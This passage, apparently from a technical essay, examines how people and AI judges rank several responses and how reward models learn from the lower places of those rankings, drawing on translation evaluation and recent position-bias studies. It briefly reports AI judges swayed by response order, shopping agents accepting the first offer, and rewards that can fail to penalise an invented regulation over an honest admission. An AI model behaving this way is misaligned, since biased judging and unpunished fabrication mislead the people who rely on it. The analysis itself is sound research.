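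Koo and colleagues also had other crowd workers compare answers in pairs, and these workers' average RBO was lower, between 0.39 and 0.50. This doesn't show that pairs are worse than lists of 13, because the researchers built these rankings from a random sample of pairs, used different workers, and in two of the three tests planted a distraction, such as a false claim that 85% of people preferred one answer. Workers' choices favoured one length over the other only 52% of the time, which is some evidence against the suspected shortcut of simply picking the longer or shorter answer.

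### Why translation evaluators stopped ranking

Machine translation researchers have asked people to judge competing outputs for much longer. Their main forum is WMT, an annual workshop, later a conference, where teams enter translation systems and people judge the results. WMT has changed its judging format several times.

In 2006 judges rated each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how much of the meaning it preserved. From 2007 they ranked several translations of the same sentence instead. According to Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, the organisers switched to ranking to improve agreement between judges and between one judge's repeated answers. For many years judges ranked up to five translations at a time, although Vilar and colleagues had argued in 2007 that choosing between two was simpler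 and more intuitive.

In 2017, WMT went back to judging one translation at a time. It replaced ranking with direct assessment, in which judges move a slider to score each translation from 0 to 100. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, attribute the change to the number of comparisons, which grows with the square of the number of systems. Graham estimated in *Direct Assessment*, a set of slides for the 2016 conference, that ranking took about eight hours of judging per system and scoring took two and a half. The two methods put the systems in much the same order, with correlations of at least 0.92.

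None of these reasons involves judges neglecting the translations they ranked fourth or fifth. Serious neglect might have made the two methods' results differ. The high correlations suggest that any neglect did little harm to the overall ranking of systems, though that ranking averages over thousands of judgements and could hide much carelessness in individual ones. The judges also had less to read than people ranking chatbot answers. In the Chinese news that Song and colleagues used, a passage came to about 32 English words, so five translations would make about 160 words.

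Raters also missed important differences when they judged one short text at a time. Direct assessment, which works this way, gave reliable results when each item received 15 or more judgements, but as systems improved, it wrongly placed high-quality human translations below machine output. In 2021 WMT introduced Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which experts mark each error in a translation and record its type and severity.

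Expertise accounts for some of this. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, had people rank three English translations of each Chinese sentence, two by machines and one by a person. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as κ in the earlier conversion. Kappa was 0.254 between two professional translators and 0.130 among three researchers who spoke both languages but had no translation qualifications. The professionals also saw a wider gap between the human translation and the better machine translation. The untrained judges' agreement was close to chance even with only three short items to rank, probably because of what they failed to notice in each translation.

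The wording of the question also affects agreement. Licht and colleagues had professional translators judge one translation at a time, and found an average kappa of 0.43 with a general quality scale and 0.55 with a scale that covered only whether the meaning matched. These figures measure agreement on scores, so they are not comparable with those for rankings, but agreement rose by 0.12 with no change in the number of texts on the screen. Koehn's (2025) retrospective slides, *20 Years of WMT*, still list agreement between judges as a struggle.

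### What a second translation adds

A second response can help people notice things about the first, even if each extra response also drains attention, as the argument against long lists holds. Song and colleagues tested this with professional translators, who judged news translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways. Agreement is on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

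| Task | Agreement, Chinese to English | Agreement, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark errors, two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choose the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The effect on errors was much larger. When two translations of a Chinese sentence contained the same error, translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Consistency also improved by about 20 points between translations that nobody had seen together, perhaps because making comparisons had helped the translators notice errors. In a sample of 50 Chinese passages, many of the accuracy errors that translators marked side by side were ones they had not marked when they saw the translation alone. An invented regulation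 in one refund answer might likewise be easier to notice beside an answer that doesn't mention it.

Part of the difference could have another cause, since the translators did the one-at-a-time work in 2023 and the rest in 2024. Choosing the better translation without marking errors brought little or no gain in agreement over single judgements. Song and colleagues suggest that weighing accuracy, style and everything else at once is mentally demanding, and that marking errors first makes the decision clearer. This favours InstructGPT's procedure of judging each response before comparing it with others. Song and colleagues also found that people agreed most on the shortest passages in both side-by-side tasks, which fits the idea that the amount of text matters as well as the number of options.

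Going from two responses to three or four could further increase the benefit of contrast, or the effort of keeping them all in mind could cancel it out.

### Agreement at each place

None of these studies isolates the effect of list length. The studies that used picks from four, pairs, rankings of up to nine and rankings of 13 also differed in their raters, texts, pay, instructions and measures of agreement. None reports agreement separately for the top, middle and bottom of a ranking. The first two steps of the argument are therefore untested on model responses, the material that matters most, and the little evidence available suggests that skill, instructions and the similarity of the responses have more influence than length.

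Existing data could fill part of the gap, because all six of Koo and colleagues' workers ranked the same 50 lists. A researcher could use four of the workers to establish a consensus order for each list, then check how often the other two agree on the order of the answers in first and second place, and of those in twelfth and thirteenth. Keeping these two out of the consensus would prevent their mistakes from affecting which answers count as the bottom ones. Lower agreement at the bottom would support the second step, provided that the answers there differed in quality as much as those at the top. The black bars would help to check this, since two answers with the bar between them are unlikely to be equally good.

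OpenAI could compare its labellers' agreement on lists of four responses with their agreement on lists of nine. The comparison would be fair only if list length were unrelated to the kind of prompt. If labellers saw nine responses to simple requests and four to difficult ones, the longer lists could show higher agreement even if labellers had read them less carefully.

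## AI judges that see the whole list

In listwise judging, an AI judge processes every response, but some can still affect its verdict less than others. In the experiments so far, the main cause is position bias, a change in judgement caused only by the order of the responses. The judge gives too little weight to responses in one part of the list, whether they are good or bad, and which part that is varies between experiments.

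### Choosing one option from hundreds

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave language models a question and a numbered list of options with only one right answer, and lengthened the list from 5 options to 160. The tasks included finding the passage relevant to a question, choosing a diagnosis for a hospital patient and classifying scientific papers. Accuracy fell on every task as the list grew.

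| Model | Task | Accuracy, 5 options | Accuracy, 160 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Passages | 88.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Passages | 95.3% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | Passages | 99.3% | 91.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Diagnosis | 85.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Diagnosis | 98.5% | 77.5% |

Random guessing also becomes less accurate as lists grow, from 20% with 5 options to 0.6% with 160, but the models' accuracy kept falling when Lin and colleagues extended the diagnosis lists further. GPT-5.4 scored 68% with 320 options and 49% with 640, while Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B all scored 9% or less with 640.

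Asking the models to reason first, criticise their own choice or study worked examples sometimes raised accuracy but did not stop the decline. Having them compare options two at a time and combine the results did not stop it either.

### More text or more rivals

A list of 160 options is also a long prompt, and models often do worse with long prompts. To test whether prompt length explained the drop in accuracy, Lin and colleagues kept the options the same and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. On the passage task, accuracy changed very little or improved. On the diagnosis task, accuracy fell by up to 8.5 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 5.5 for the other two models, much less than it fell with the longer lists.

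However, the padding was easy to ignore because it was one short paragraph, repeated up to 160 times, stating that it contained nothing relevant to the question. It also added only about half as much text as 160 passages. A second control is more convincing because it used text that the model had to consider. It lengthened the wrong options, which increased the average prompt for 160 diagnoses from 13,120 to 20,075 tokens but did not consistently reproduce the decline that came with more options.

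Accuracy fell on the classification task even though its 160 options came to only about 1,400 tokens, fewer than in nine 400-word chatbot answers. This is another reason to doubt that length is the main cause.

Lin and colleagues then measured how strongly the models favoured the right answer. They scored each option by the log probability that the model would answer with its number, then subtracted the strongest wrong option's score from the right option's score. The gap shrank as the list grew. On the passage task, after adjusting for answer length, it fell from 1.97 to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B, from 0.57 to −0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.75 to −0.45 for Phi-4-mini. A negative gap means the strongest wrong option outscored the right answer on average.

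In the main analysis, the right answer's score fell sharply while the strongest rival's stayed fairly stable. Lin and colleagues concluded that the models were losing confidence in the right answer, and that stronger rivals were not the main cause. But probabilities have to add up to one, so these scores can't separate the two explanations.

Suppose a model chooses according to the Plackett-Luce formula, in which an option's probability is its worth divided by the total worth of all the options. With five options, the right answer has a worth of 90, the strongest rival has 4, and the total is 100, so their probabilities are 0.90 and 0.04. With 160 options, the right answer still has a worth of 90, but the strongest rival has 12 and the total is 300, so their probabilities are 0.30 and 0.04. The right answer's worth is unchanged and the strongest rival's has tripled, but from the probabilities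 alone, the model seems to have lost confidence in the right answer. Part of the decline may reflect a harder question, because a longer list is more likely to contain a strong rival.

### Early options and attention weights

Lin and colleagues kept the wrong options fixed and moved only the right answer. The later the right answer came, the less often the model chose it, and the effect grew with the length of the list. Stronger wrong options cannot explain why position mattered, because only the order changed.

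To see what the model chose when it missed the right answer, the researchers first identified the wrong option it preferred before the right answer was added. The model usually switched to the right answer if that answer appeared early in the list, but more often kept its original choice if it appeared late. Accuracy recovered slightly for some of the stronger models when the right answer was at the very end.

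The models' choices also clustered near the start of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. With 160 diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%. The models still favoured early options when the researchers numbered the list backwards, so a bias towards small numbers does not explain the pattern.

The attention weights did not reveal this preference for early options. With 80 passages to choose from, Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list, and Phi-4-mini gave more to the later options, but both mostly chose early ones. A developer who relied on the attention weights would have thought Llama-3.1-8B was treating all the options alike and would have expected Phi-4-mini to neglect the early options.

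By the working definition of evaluation, these models evaluated late options less fully, since the same improvement in quality had less effect on the verdict when it came in a late option. However, the experiment tested only which option the models chose, and they did not have to rank the rest.

### Smaller groups and shuffled orders

Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. One divides the options into small groups, has the model pick a winner from each, and repeats this with the winners until one is left. The other shows the model the whole list in several random orders, collects the winners, and has the model choose among them. They reported gains of roughly 20 points from both methods with 160 options, on both the passage and diagnosis tasks. Their detailed figures for Llama-3.1-8B on the passage task are:

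| Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the list | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Small groups | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 |
| Shuffled orders | 76.5% | 5.8 | 8.7 |

The gains here are 13.5 points for groups and 19 for shuffling. However, when Lin and colleagues repeated the shuffling with five random seeds, it averaged only 54.4% for the same model, task and list length. That is slightly worse than a single pass and hard to reconcile with 76.5%, so the benefit of shuffling is less certain than it appears from the table.

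The method with groups fails if the right answer loses in an early round, because later rounds cannot bring it back. This happened more often as lists grew. Groups of 10 or 20 generally worked better than smaller ones. Larger groups need fewer rounds, but the result also suggests these models could still compare 10 or 20 options reasonably well. Both remedies name a single winner, so they would not directly produce a full ranking.

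### The same films in 20 orders

Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, studied complete rankings. They gave three models, each with 3 to 7 billion parameters, a person's history and a list of 15, 25 or 50 films or books to rank for that person. Each model ranked every list 20 times, with the items shuffled randomly each time. The researchers took the rankings directly from the model's probabilities, which give the same result for the same prompt, so any differences between rankings of a list came from the order of its items.

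They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, averages 0 for unrelated rankings, and is −1 for a complete reversal. A list of 25 responses has 300 pairs. If two rankings agree on the order of 245 pairs and disagree on 55, τ is (245 − 55)/300, or 0.63.

These are the average correlations for 25 films:

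| Method | Llama-3B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Combine three shuffled passes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Pick the best, remove it, reshuffle and repeat | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| STELLA | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

With a single pass, changing the order of the films reversed the ranking of about one pair in five. The results for books were similar, at 0.62 to 0.70. Some of these reversals may be harmless, because an earlier stage had already selected the films as good matches for the person, and many may have been about equally suitable.

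STELLA, a method for correcting position bias, gave by far the least stable rankings. But of the four methods, it most often put at least one item from the person's later history in the top five, for both films and books. For films, this hit rate rose from 56% to 59% with Llama-3B and from 48% to 55% with Mistral-7B.

A ranking can have a better top five and still be less stable because the hit rate ignores the order below fifth place. Pairs among the other 20 films make up 190 of the 300 pairs. If a judge always put the same five films at the top, in the same order, and shuffled the rest, the hit rate would never change and τ would average only 0.37. STELLA's values are lower, so the films in its top five must also have changed. Even then, the hit rate can stay the same, because only one of the five films has to be suitable.

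STELLA's design probably explains much of this. It has the model rank the list again, presented in up to ten further orders, but uses only the position of each winner to update its estimate of which film is best. Most of the 25 films can never win, so it provides little information about how they compare with one another. Winner-only judgements from people have the same limitation.

Bito and colleagues also checked how often films in each list position reached the top five. When Llama-3B made a single pass, films listed early reached it less often than films listed later, at all three list lengths. STELLA made the chances more even, although its rankings were the least consistent. A judge that ranked at random would have no position bias on average, so a developer also needs to check whether the same response keeps its rank when the input order changes.

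The disadvantage of coming early is the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found. Differences between models can't fully explain this, because both teams tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. It had trouble switching to late answers when it classified scientific papers, but favoured late films when it ranked them by a person's taste. The task, the prompt and the way researchers extract the verdict may all affect the direction. A developer therefore can't correct for position by assuming that the first or last response always has an advantage.

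### The case for listwise judging

Judging responses separately can also lower accuracy. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared separate scoring with joint judging of two to four translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 56% of pairs correctly when it scored translations separately, and 70% when it saw them together. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 52% to 68%.

One reason is that scores bunch at the top of the scale when the judge rates each response separately. Depending on the set of translations, Gemini gave the maximum score to 28% to 64% of them when it saw one at a time, and to 22% to 40% when it saw them together. Two translations with the same score count as a tie, which is wrong if one is better.

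Judging responses together also made plausible errors easier to spot. On difficult passages with idioms and slang, Gemini preferred an expert's translation to a machine's 51% of the time when it scored them separately and 89% of the time when it saw both together. The human translators in Song and colleagues' study marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. But Yang and colleagues warn that the judge they trained may become less accurate with groups much larger than those it trained on.

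In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the most direct argument for longer lists. They trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to read a written principle, such as a preference for accuracy over length, along with a prompt and several responses. The judge reasons about the responses, scores each from 1 to 5 and ranks them all.

On RM-Bench, an existing test of reward models, RewardAnything scored 86.4%, compared with 83.9% for the next-best model and 77.4% for GPT-4.1. Its lead was larger on the hard part of the test, where a correct but plain answer is compared with a wrong one that is longer and better presented. It scored 84.4% there, and the next-best model scored 76.7%. This matters for the refund example, in which the answer with the invented regulation reads well. But RewardAnything was also trained to follow principles, and the principle it was given here put accuracy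 first, so seeing several responses together is not the only possible reason for its success.

Yu and colleagues isolated the value of lists better on their own test, which has 1,002 rankings containing 31,806 pairs. That is about 32 pairs per ranking, so a typical list had eight or nine responses. RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of the pairs correctly, close to GPT-4.1's 82.5%. When the researchers split its training lists into pairs, accuracy fell to 73.2%, but the version trained on pairs may have been at a disadvantage because the test used lists.

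Another concern is how Yu and colleagues made the answer key. They had four AI judges, including GPT-4.1, rank all the responses, and combined the rankings into a consensus. Two people then checked each consensus ranking, and the researchers kept it only if both accepted it. If the AI judges shared a blind spot and the people missed it too, a new judge with the same blind spot would count as correct.

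Cost is the stronger argument. These are the figures for ranking ten responses:

| Method | Model calls | Responses to process, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response separately | 10 | 10 |
| Compare every pair once | 45 | 90 |
| Rank the whole list | 1 | 10 |

A developer could rank the list in four shuffled orders and still process fewer than half as many responses as when comparing every pair. The extra runs matter at scale, so *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) proposes training the model to correct for position instead of averaging many runs.

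Some systems rank only part of the list together. In *RankBuffer* (2026), an AI judge ranks eight responses per prompt to train a model. The judge compares each response separately with stored answers of known rank, and ranks responses together only if they fall between the same two stored answers. The trained model averaged 57.3 points on four tests, 3.8 more than the best method that scored responses separately. Other ranking methods, including tournaments, scored about the same or lower and needed more judging. The same AI judge supplied the training rewards and graded all four tests, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences.

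### Lists of four to ten

Most of these results favour joint judging on lists of two to ten, while the largest losses come from lists of dozens or hundreds. Developers who train on ranked responses usually use short lists, as in InstructGPT and *RankBuffer*. The losses with 160 options are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but short lists have problems too.

*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which an AI judge ranked all the responses to a prompt in one call. When ranking for humor, Qwen 72B put the first response it saw in last place 67% of the time, and Llama 70B did so 39% of the time. Chance would be 20% if there were five responses, as in the study's human check. On some other tasks, the figure was well below 20%, so even the same judge's bias varied by task.

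Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested judges on four responses written in different styles, with a prompt that suited only one of them. The best listwise judge, Qwen3-235B, picked the right response 49.3% of the time, and the best ordinary reward model 49.2%. But when the researchers reworded the prompt twice without changing its meaning, Qwen3-235B gave the same full ranking all three times in only 16% of cases, compared with 58% for the reward model. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 10% of cases, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in 1.6%.

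These figures may exaggerate the problem. The prompt called for one style, so the other three responses had no obvious correct order. A judge that always picked the same winner and ordered the rest at random would repeat its full ranking only 2.8% of the time. The two larger models repeated their rankings more often than that, which suggests they were not just guessing at the lower places, although a consistent position bias could also make rankings repeat.

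Ji, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ChatGPT's Ability to Rank Content*, had ChatGPT judge five responses to each of 3,000 Chinese prompts. Its top choice matched people's 68% of the time when it scored the responses separately, but only 35% of the time when it ranked all five together. Its overall order matched people's almost equally well, with correlations of 0.53 for separate scoring and 0.50 for joint ranking. Length limits cut off some responses in the joint prompts, but current models have much longer limits and would avoid this.

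A fall in accuracy from pairs to short lists may also be mostly due to the greater number of chances to make a mistake. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that AI judges were less accurate at picking out a sound piece of research-agent work when it appeared with four to seven flawed alternatives than when it appeared with one. If a judge has a 90% chance of preferring the sound work to each flawed one, and its errors are independent, it will prefer the sound work to all of five alternatives only 59% of the time. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports that, with eight candidates, the value of a judge's ranking also depends on how many are correct.

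### How stronger models do

Most of the judges in the long-list experiments were small models. The strongest, GPT-5.4, handled long lists much better than the open models, but Lin and colleagues reported only its accuracy, not whether it favoured early options. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

Tests with two responses cover more of the stronger models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed judges each pair in both orders and measured how far the win rate of the response shown first was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 for Qwen 3 8B, and it was generally smaller for frontier and reasoning models. It was 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so models from the same family can differ greatly.

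Recent models can also be biased by the order of the responses. In *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping two summaries changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs, and on 794 of them it chose the summary shown second in both orders. Swapping changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict on only 142 pairs, and its preference for the second summary was much weaker.

Stronger models can also stop too early when nothing makes them look at every option. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and received proposals from businesses one at a time. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time without waiting for others. This resembles satisficing, but unlike these agents, a judge ranking a list already has all the responses in its prompt.

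The trend is encouraging, but none of these studies measured how reordering a list of four to ten long responses affects a current frontier model's judgments. Developers who use such a model as a judge would need to run that test themselves.

### Weak or badly placed

In the snack and reading experiments, people tended to neglect the options they liked less, and position had no clear effect on which snack they chose. For AI judges, the evidence suggests that options get neglected because of their position in the list. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the right answer had less influence when it came late, even though it was the best option wherever it appeared.

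That experiment moved only the best option, though, so it can't show how carefully a judge compares two weak ones. A judge could neglect both weak responses and badly placed ones. RewardAnything's training may encourage some neglect of close pairs, because it penalises the judge more for reversing two responses that are far apart in quality than two that are close. If the responses in seventh and eighth place are nearly equal, the judge receives only a small penalty for reversing them.

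A researcher could separate the two kinds of neglect by planting flaws and varying position at the same time. The researcher would take one strong response and one weak one, make a sound and a flawed version of each, and put each of the four versions in every position in a list of nine. That makes 36 lists per prompt. The judge should rank each list several times, with the other eight responses shuffled each time. The list must also include responses worse than the weak one, so that a flaw can lower the weak one's rank.

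If the flaw lowers the strong response by three places when that response comes first but by only one when it comes sixth, the judge is neglecting late positions. If the flaw lowers the weak response less than the strong one at every position, the judge is neglecting weak responses. The experiment is practical, since Bito and colleagues already put suitable films in every position, five times each, to calibrate STELLA.

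If developers shuffle the responses, bad placement hurts good and bad ones equally often, and many of the errors will cancel out over enough prompts. If they always list an older model's answers first, position bias will consistently help or harm that model. Shuffling doesn't help when the judge misses a flaw in every position.

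## What reward models learn from the lower places

If raters order the bottom of a ranking carelessly, this does harm only if training passes that order on to the model. Developers can train on a ranking by splitting it into pairs, by fitting a formula to the whole order, or by turning each place directly into a reward. In their basic forms, all three methods give the order of the last two responses at least as much influence as the order of the first two, so the third step of the argument against long lists is largely correct. The amount of harm depends on what the developer wants the model to learn.

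### Splitting the ranking into pairs

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into all its pairs and trained the reward model on them with the Bradley-Terry formula. When they shuffled the pairs from every prompt into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, matching the training rankings too closely and predicting new ones badly. A response in a list of nine belongs to eight pairs, so shuffling could make the model update on the same text eight separate times.

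Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch stopped the overfitting. The reward model scored each response only once, which saved a good deal of computing, and all of a prompt's pairs contributed to a single update. Each batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

For one ranking of K responses, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log P(winner over loser)

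where the sum runs over every pair. Dividing by the number of pairs gives each prompt the same total weight, so long lists do not drown out short ones. A pair from a ranking of four counts for a sixth of its prompt's weight, and a pair from a ranking of nine for a thirty-sixth. Within a list, the pair in eighth and ninth place counts as much as the pair in first and second.

The effect is easiest to see at the start of training, when the scores are roughly equal. Each comparison then pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down by the same amount. In a list of nine, the first response has eight wins, the fifth has four wins and four losses, and the last has eight losses. The net push on each score is proportional to

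1 − 2p/(K − 1)

where p is the number of responses ranked above it. The push falls by the same amount at every place, so a mistake between the last two changes the scores as much as a mistake between the first two.

### Twenty-one coin flips

Suppose a rater ranks nine responses, carefully ordering the top two, correctly placing both above the rest, and ordering the other seven at random. Of the 36 pairs, the 21 among those seven are ordered at random, and they carry 58% of the prompt's weight. If the rater ranked four responses the same way, random pairs would carry only a sixth of the weight.

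When raters order some pairs at random, the reward model learns smaller score gaps between responses. If one response beats another in a share q of the records comparing them, the Bradley-Terry model fits a score gap of ln(q/(1 − q)). Suppose careful raters prefer B to C 88% of the time, a gap of two points. If coin flips replace half of those records, B wins 69% of the time and the gap shrinks to 0.8.

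Raters seldom rank the same nine responses many times, but the same faults recur across prompts. Suppose every list contains one answer with an invented regulation, and the other answers are equally good. The rater always puts two of the good answers on top, then orders the rest, including the faulty one, at random. In a list of nine, the faulty answer loses to the top two and, on average, to half of the other six, or five of its eight comparisons. The reward model therefore learns a penalty of ln(5/3), or 0.51 points. In a list of four, the faulty answer loses an average of 2.5 of its three comparisons, and the penalty is 1.61 points. A careful rater would put it last every time, and the penalty would keep growing until some other part of training limited it.

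The agreement between InstructGPT's labellers and a test of its reward models both suggest that the labellers did not simply guess below second place. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of the labellers, and these models predicted the preferences of the others 69.6% of the time. If labellers had guessed below the top two, and lists of each length from four to nine were equally common, 48% of the pairs would have been ordered at random. To reach 69.6% overall, the models would have needed to predict an implausible 88% of the other pairs correctly.

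### Fitting the whole ranking

The Plackett-Luce model makes better use of each ranking when raters behave as it assumes, because it doesn't treat the 36 pairs as separate evidence. Zhu and colleagues also worked out how fast the errors shrink, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. With n rankings of a fixed length, the error in the weights is roughly proportional to √(d/n) under either method, so quadrupling the number of rankings roughly halves the error.

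Their guarantee for the whole-ranking method weakens as lists grow, while their guarantee for splitting does not. They think this is probably due to a loose proof rather than a real weakness in the method. Splitting counts some information more than once. Recording one of the 362,880 possible rankings of nine responses takes about 18.5 bits, while the 36 pairwise comparisons from that ranking would take 36 bits if they were independent.

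About 12.3 of those 18.5 bits record the order of the bottom seven. If the rater guessed that order, two-thirds of the record is noise that the formula treats as evidence. Plackett-Luce is especially sensitive to the end of the list, because the final choice is between only two responses and gives more information about that pair than a choice among nine does. When all the scores are equal, swapping the last two of nine responses changes the gradients on their scores eight times as much as swapping the first two. In the example of the invented regulation, the whole-ranking method learns a penalty of only 0.31 points from lists of nine, compared with 0.51 from pairs.

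Zhu and colleagues limited their analysis to short lists because people have trouble comparing many items at once. They cite a recommendation to ask for preferences among no more than seven options, and the longest lists in InstructGPT had more than that.

They also proved that accurate fitting does not guarantee good behaviour. In one of their examples, a model that always picks the response with the highest learned score loses at least 0.1 points of reward on average, no matter how many judgements the scores are learned from. It can pick a response whose score is too high because the data included few responses like it. Their remedy is pessimism, which lowers a response's score when the data cover it poorly. But their measure of coverage counts the differences between all the responses in a list, whether or not the rater compared them carefully. A fault that appeared only in pairs the rater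 ordered at random would have good coverage by this measure, so pessimism would offer little protection against it.

Whole rankings help when the lower places are reliable. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) collected five responses to each prompt from models of different ability and ranked them with a reward model. They kept only rankings in which neighbouring responses had clearly different scores. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

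Training on whole rankings worked slightly better than training on pairs for the same number of steps. The correlation between the model's order and the target order rose from 0.100 to 0.113 on a small Qwen model and from 0.448 to 0.453 on another model. Some of this gain may come from each step on a ranking using more information than a step on a pair. Haldar and colleagues' new formula for rankings raised the correlation on the small model to 0.165, so the choice of formula mattered more than the switch from pairs to rankings.

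In the same study, training on more places improved both the model's ranking of all the responses and its ability to identify the best one. This is good evidence that the lower places are useful if someone has judged them properly. However, the filter removed the close calls that a hurried rater would be most likely to guess at.

### Turning places into rewards

Some developers do without a trained reward model. The model in training answers each prompt several times, an AI judge ranks the answers, and each place earns a fixed reward. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, tested this method against several others, using the formula

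reward = 1 − 2 × position/(G − 1)

where G is the number of responses in the group and positions count from 0. This is the same expression as the push from pairs at the start of training. For a group of eight, the rewards are:

| Place | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.43 | −0.71 | −1.00 |

If the judge swaps the first two responses, one reward rises by 0.29 and the other falls by 0.29. Swapping the last two has the same effect.

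The third and fourth places earn positive rewards. If the judge chooses the top two carefully and guesses the rest, each of the other six responses has a one-in-three chance of landing there, so training will sometimes encourage the worst response in the group. The average reward for the six is −0.29, so over many prompts training still discourages such responses, but it discourages dangerous ones no more strongly than dull ones.

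These are the effects of the three methods on the answer with the invented regulation, when the rater keeps it out of the top two and guesses the other places:

| Training method | Result measured | Careful ranking | Guessing, list of 4 | Guessing, list of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into pairs | Learned penalty | Keeps growing | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| Fit the whole ranking | Learned penalty | Keeps growing | 1.08 | 0.31 |
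| Turn places into rewards | Average reward | −1.00 | −0.67 | −0.25 |

A judge that compares the responses two at a time would add less noise than one that ranks all six at once. If it flips a coin for each of the 15 pairs, each response will most likely win two or three of its five comparisons, whereas a random ranking always gives one response five wins and another none. The standard deviation of the number of wins is about a third lower with separate coin flips.

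Separate comparisons can also reveal guessing in a way that a ranking can't, because they can form contradictory cycles, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Liu and colleagues found such cycles in 5% to 9% of cases when leading AI judges compared four responses. If a judge flipped a coin for each of the 21 pairs among seven responses, the results would contain a cycle more than 99% of the time.

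Liu and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to train Qwen3-14B, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, the model scored 49.1 before training, 48.4 after training on separate ratings and 49.4 after training on ranks. It scored 51.6 when the reward was the share of comparisons each response won, and 52.9 with their own method, which discards comparisons that cause cycles. Scores varied by about a point between runs, so training on ranks achieved very little here. However, the judge's errors could have been anywhere in the list.

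### Why getting the top right may be enough

Even if the rater guesses below second place, the 15 pairs that include one of the top two responses are all correct. With enough rankings, the guesses cancel out, and the lower responses get similar scores, all below those of the top two. These scores still work for a developer who wants the model to produce the best answers. As training goes on, the model produces fewer of the poor answers, so their order matters less.

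Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, provide some evidence for this. They deliberately damaged rankings of four responses, trained models on them with the Plackett-Luce formula, and tested how well the models ordered new responses with undamaged rankings. A near-tie error swapped the two neighbours closest in quality. A top-rank error moved a lower response into first place. These are the values of Kendall's τ between each model's order and the undamaged one:

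| Training rankings | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.288 | 0.362 |
| Near-tie errors in 40% | 0.268 | 0.348 |
| Near-tie errors in all | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| Top-rank errors in 40% | 0.243 | 0.321 |
| Top-rank errors in all | 0.119 | 0.103 |

Swapping the two closest responses in every ranking did about as much harm as moving the last response to first place in 40% of rankings. But the swap reverses only one of a ranking's six pairs, while the move reverses three. The closest pair could also be the top two, so the swaps were not limited to the lower places. The experiment shows that small mistakes do less harm than large ones, which is reassuring if the lower responses are nearly equal. It does not show what happens when raters scramble seven responses that differ a lot.

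The lower places can help even when the top is wrong. When every ranking had errors at the top, Qwen3-8B scored 0.103 after training on whole rankings but only 0.039 after ordinary DPO, which used one chosen and one rejected response. The smaller model showed a similar difference. Discarding the lower places is therefore risky if raters also make serious mistakes at the top.

### When a model must choose between bad answers

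A reward model needs to learn which of the worse answers is better, because the model being trained cannot always produce the best one. Suppose that model cannot correctly answer a question about an airline's refund rules. It can admit this or invent a regulation, and raters would place both answers below a correct one. If raters guess the order of these two, the reward model learns no preference between them, and training does not favor honesty. The same problem arises on any prompt too hard for the model, and early in training, when most of its answers are poor.

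A common step in reinforcement learning can make this worse. Many methods, including those that Liu and colleagues tested, rescale the scores within each group of responses:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

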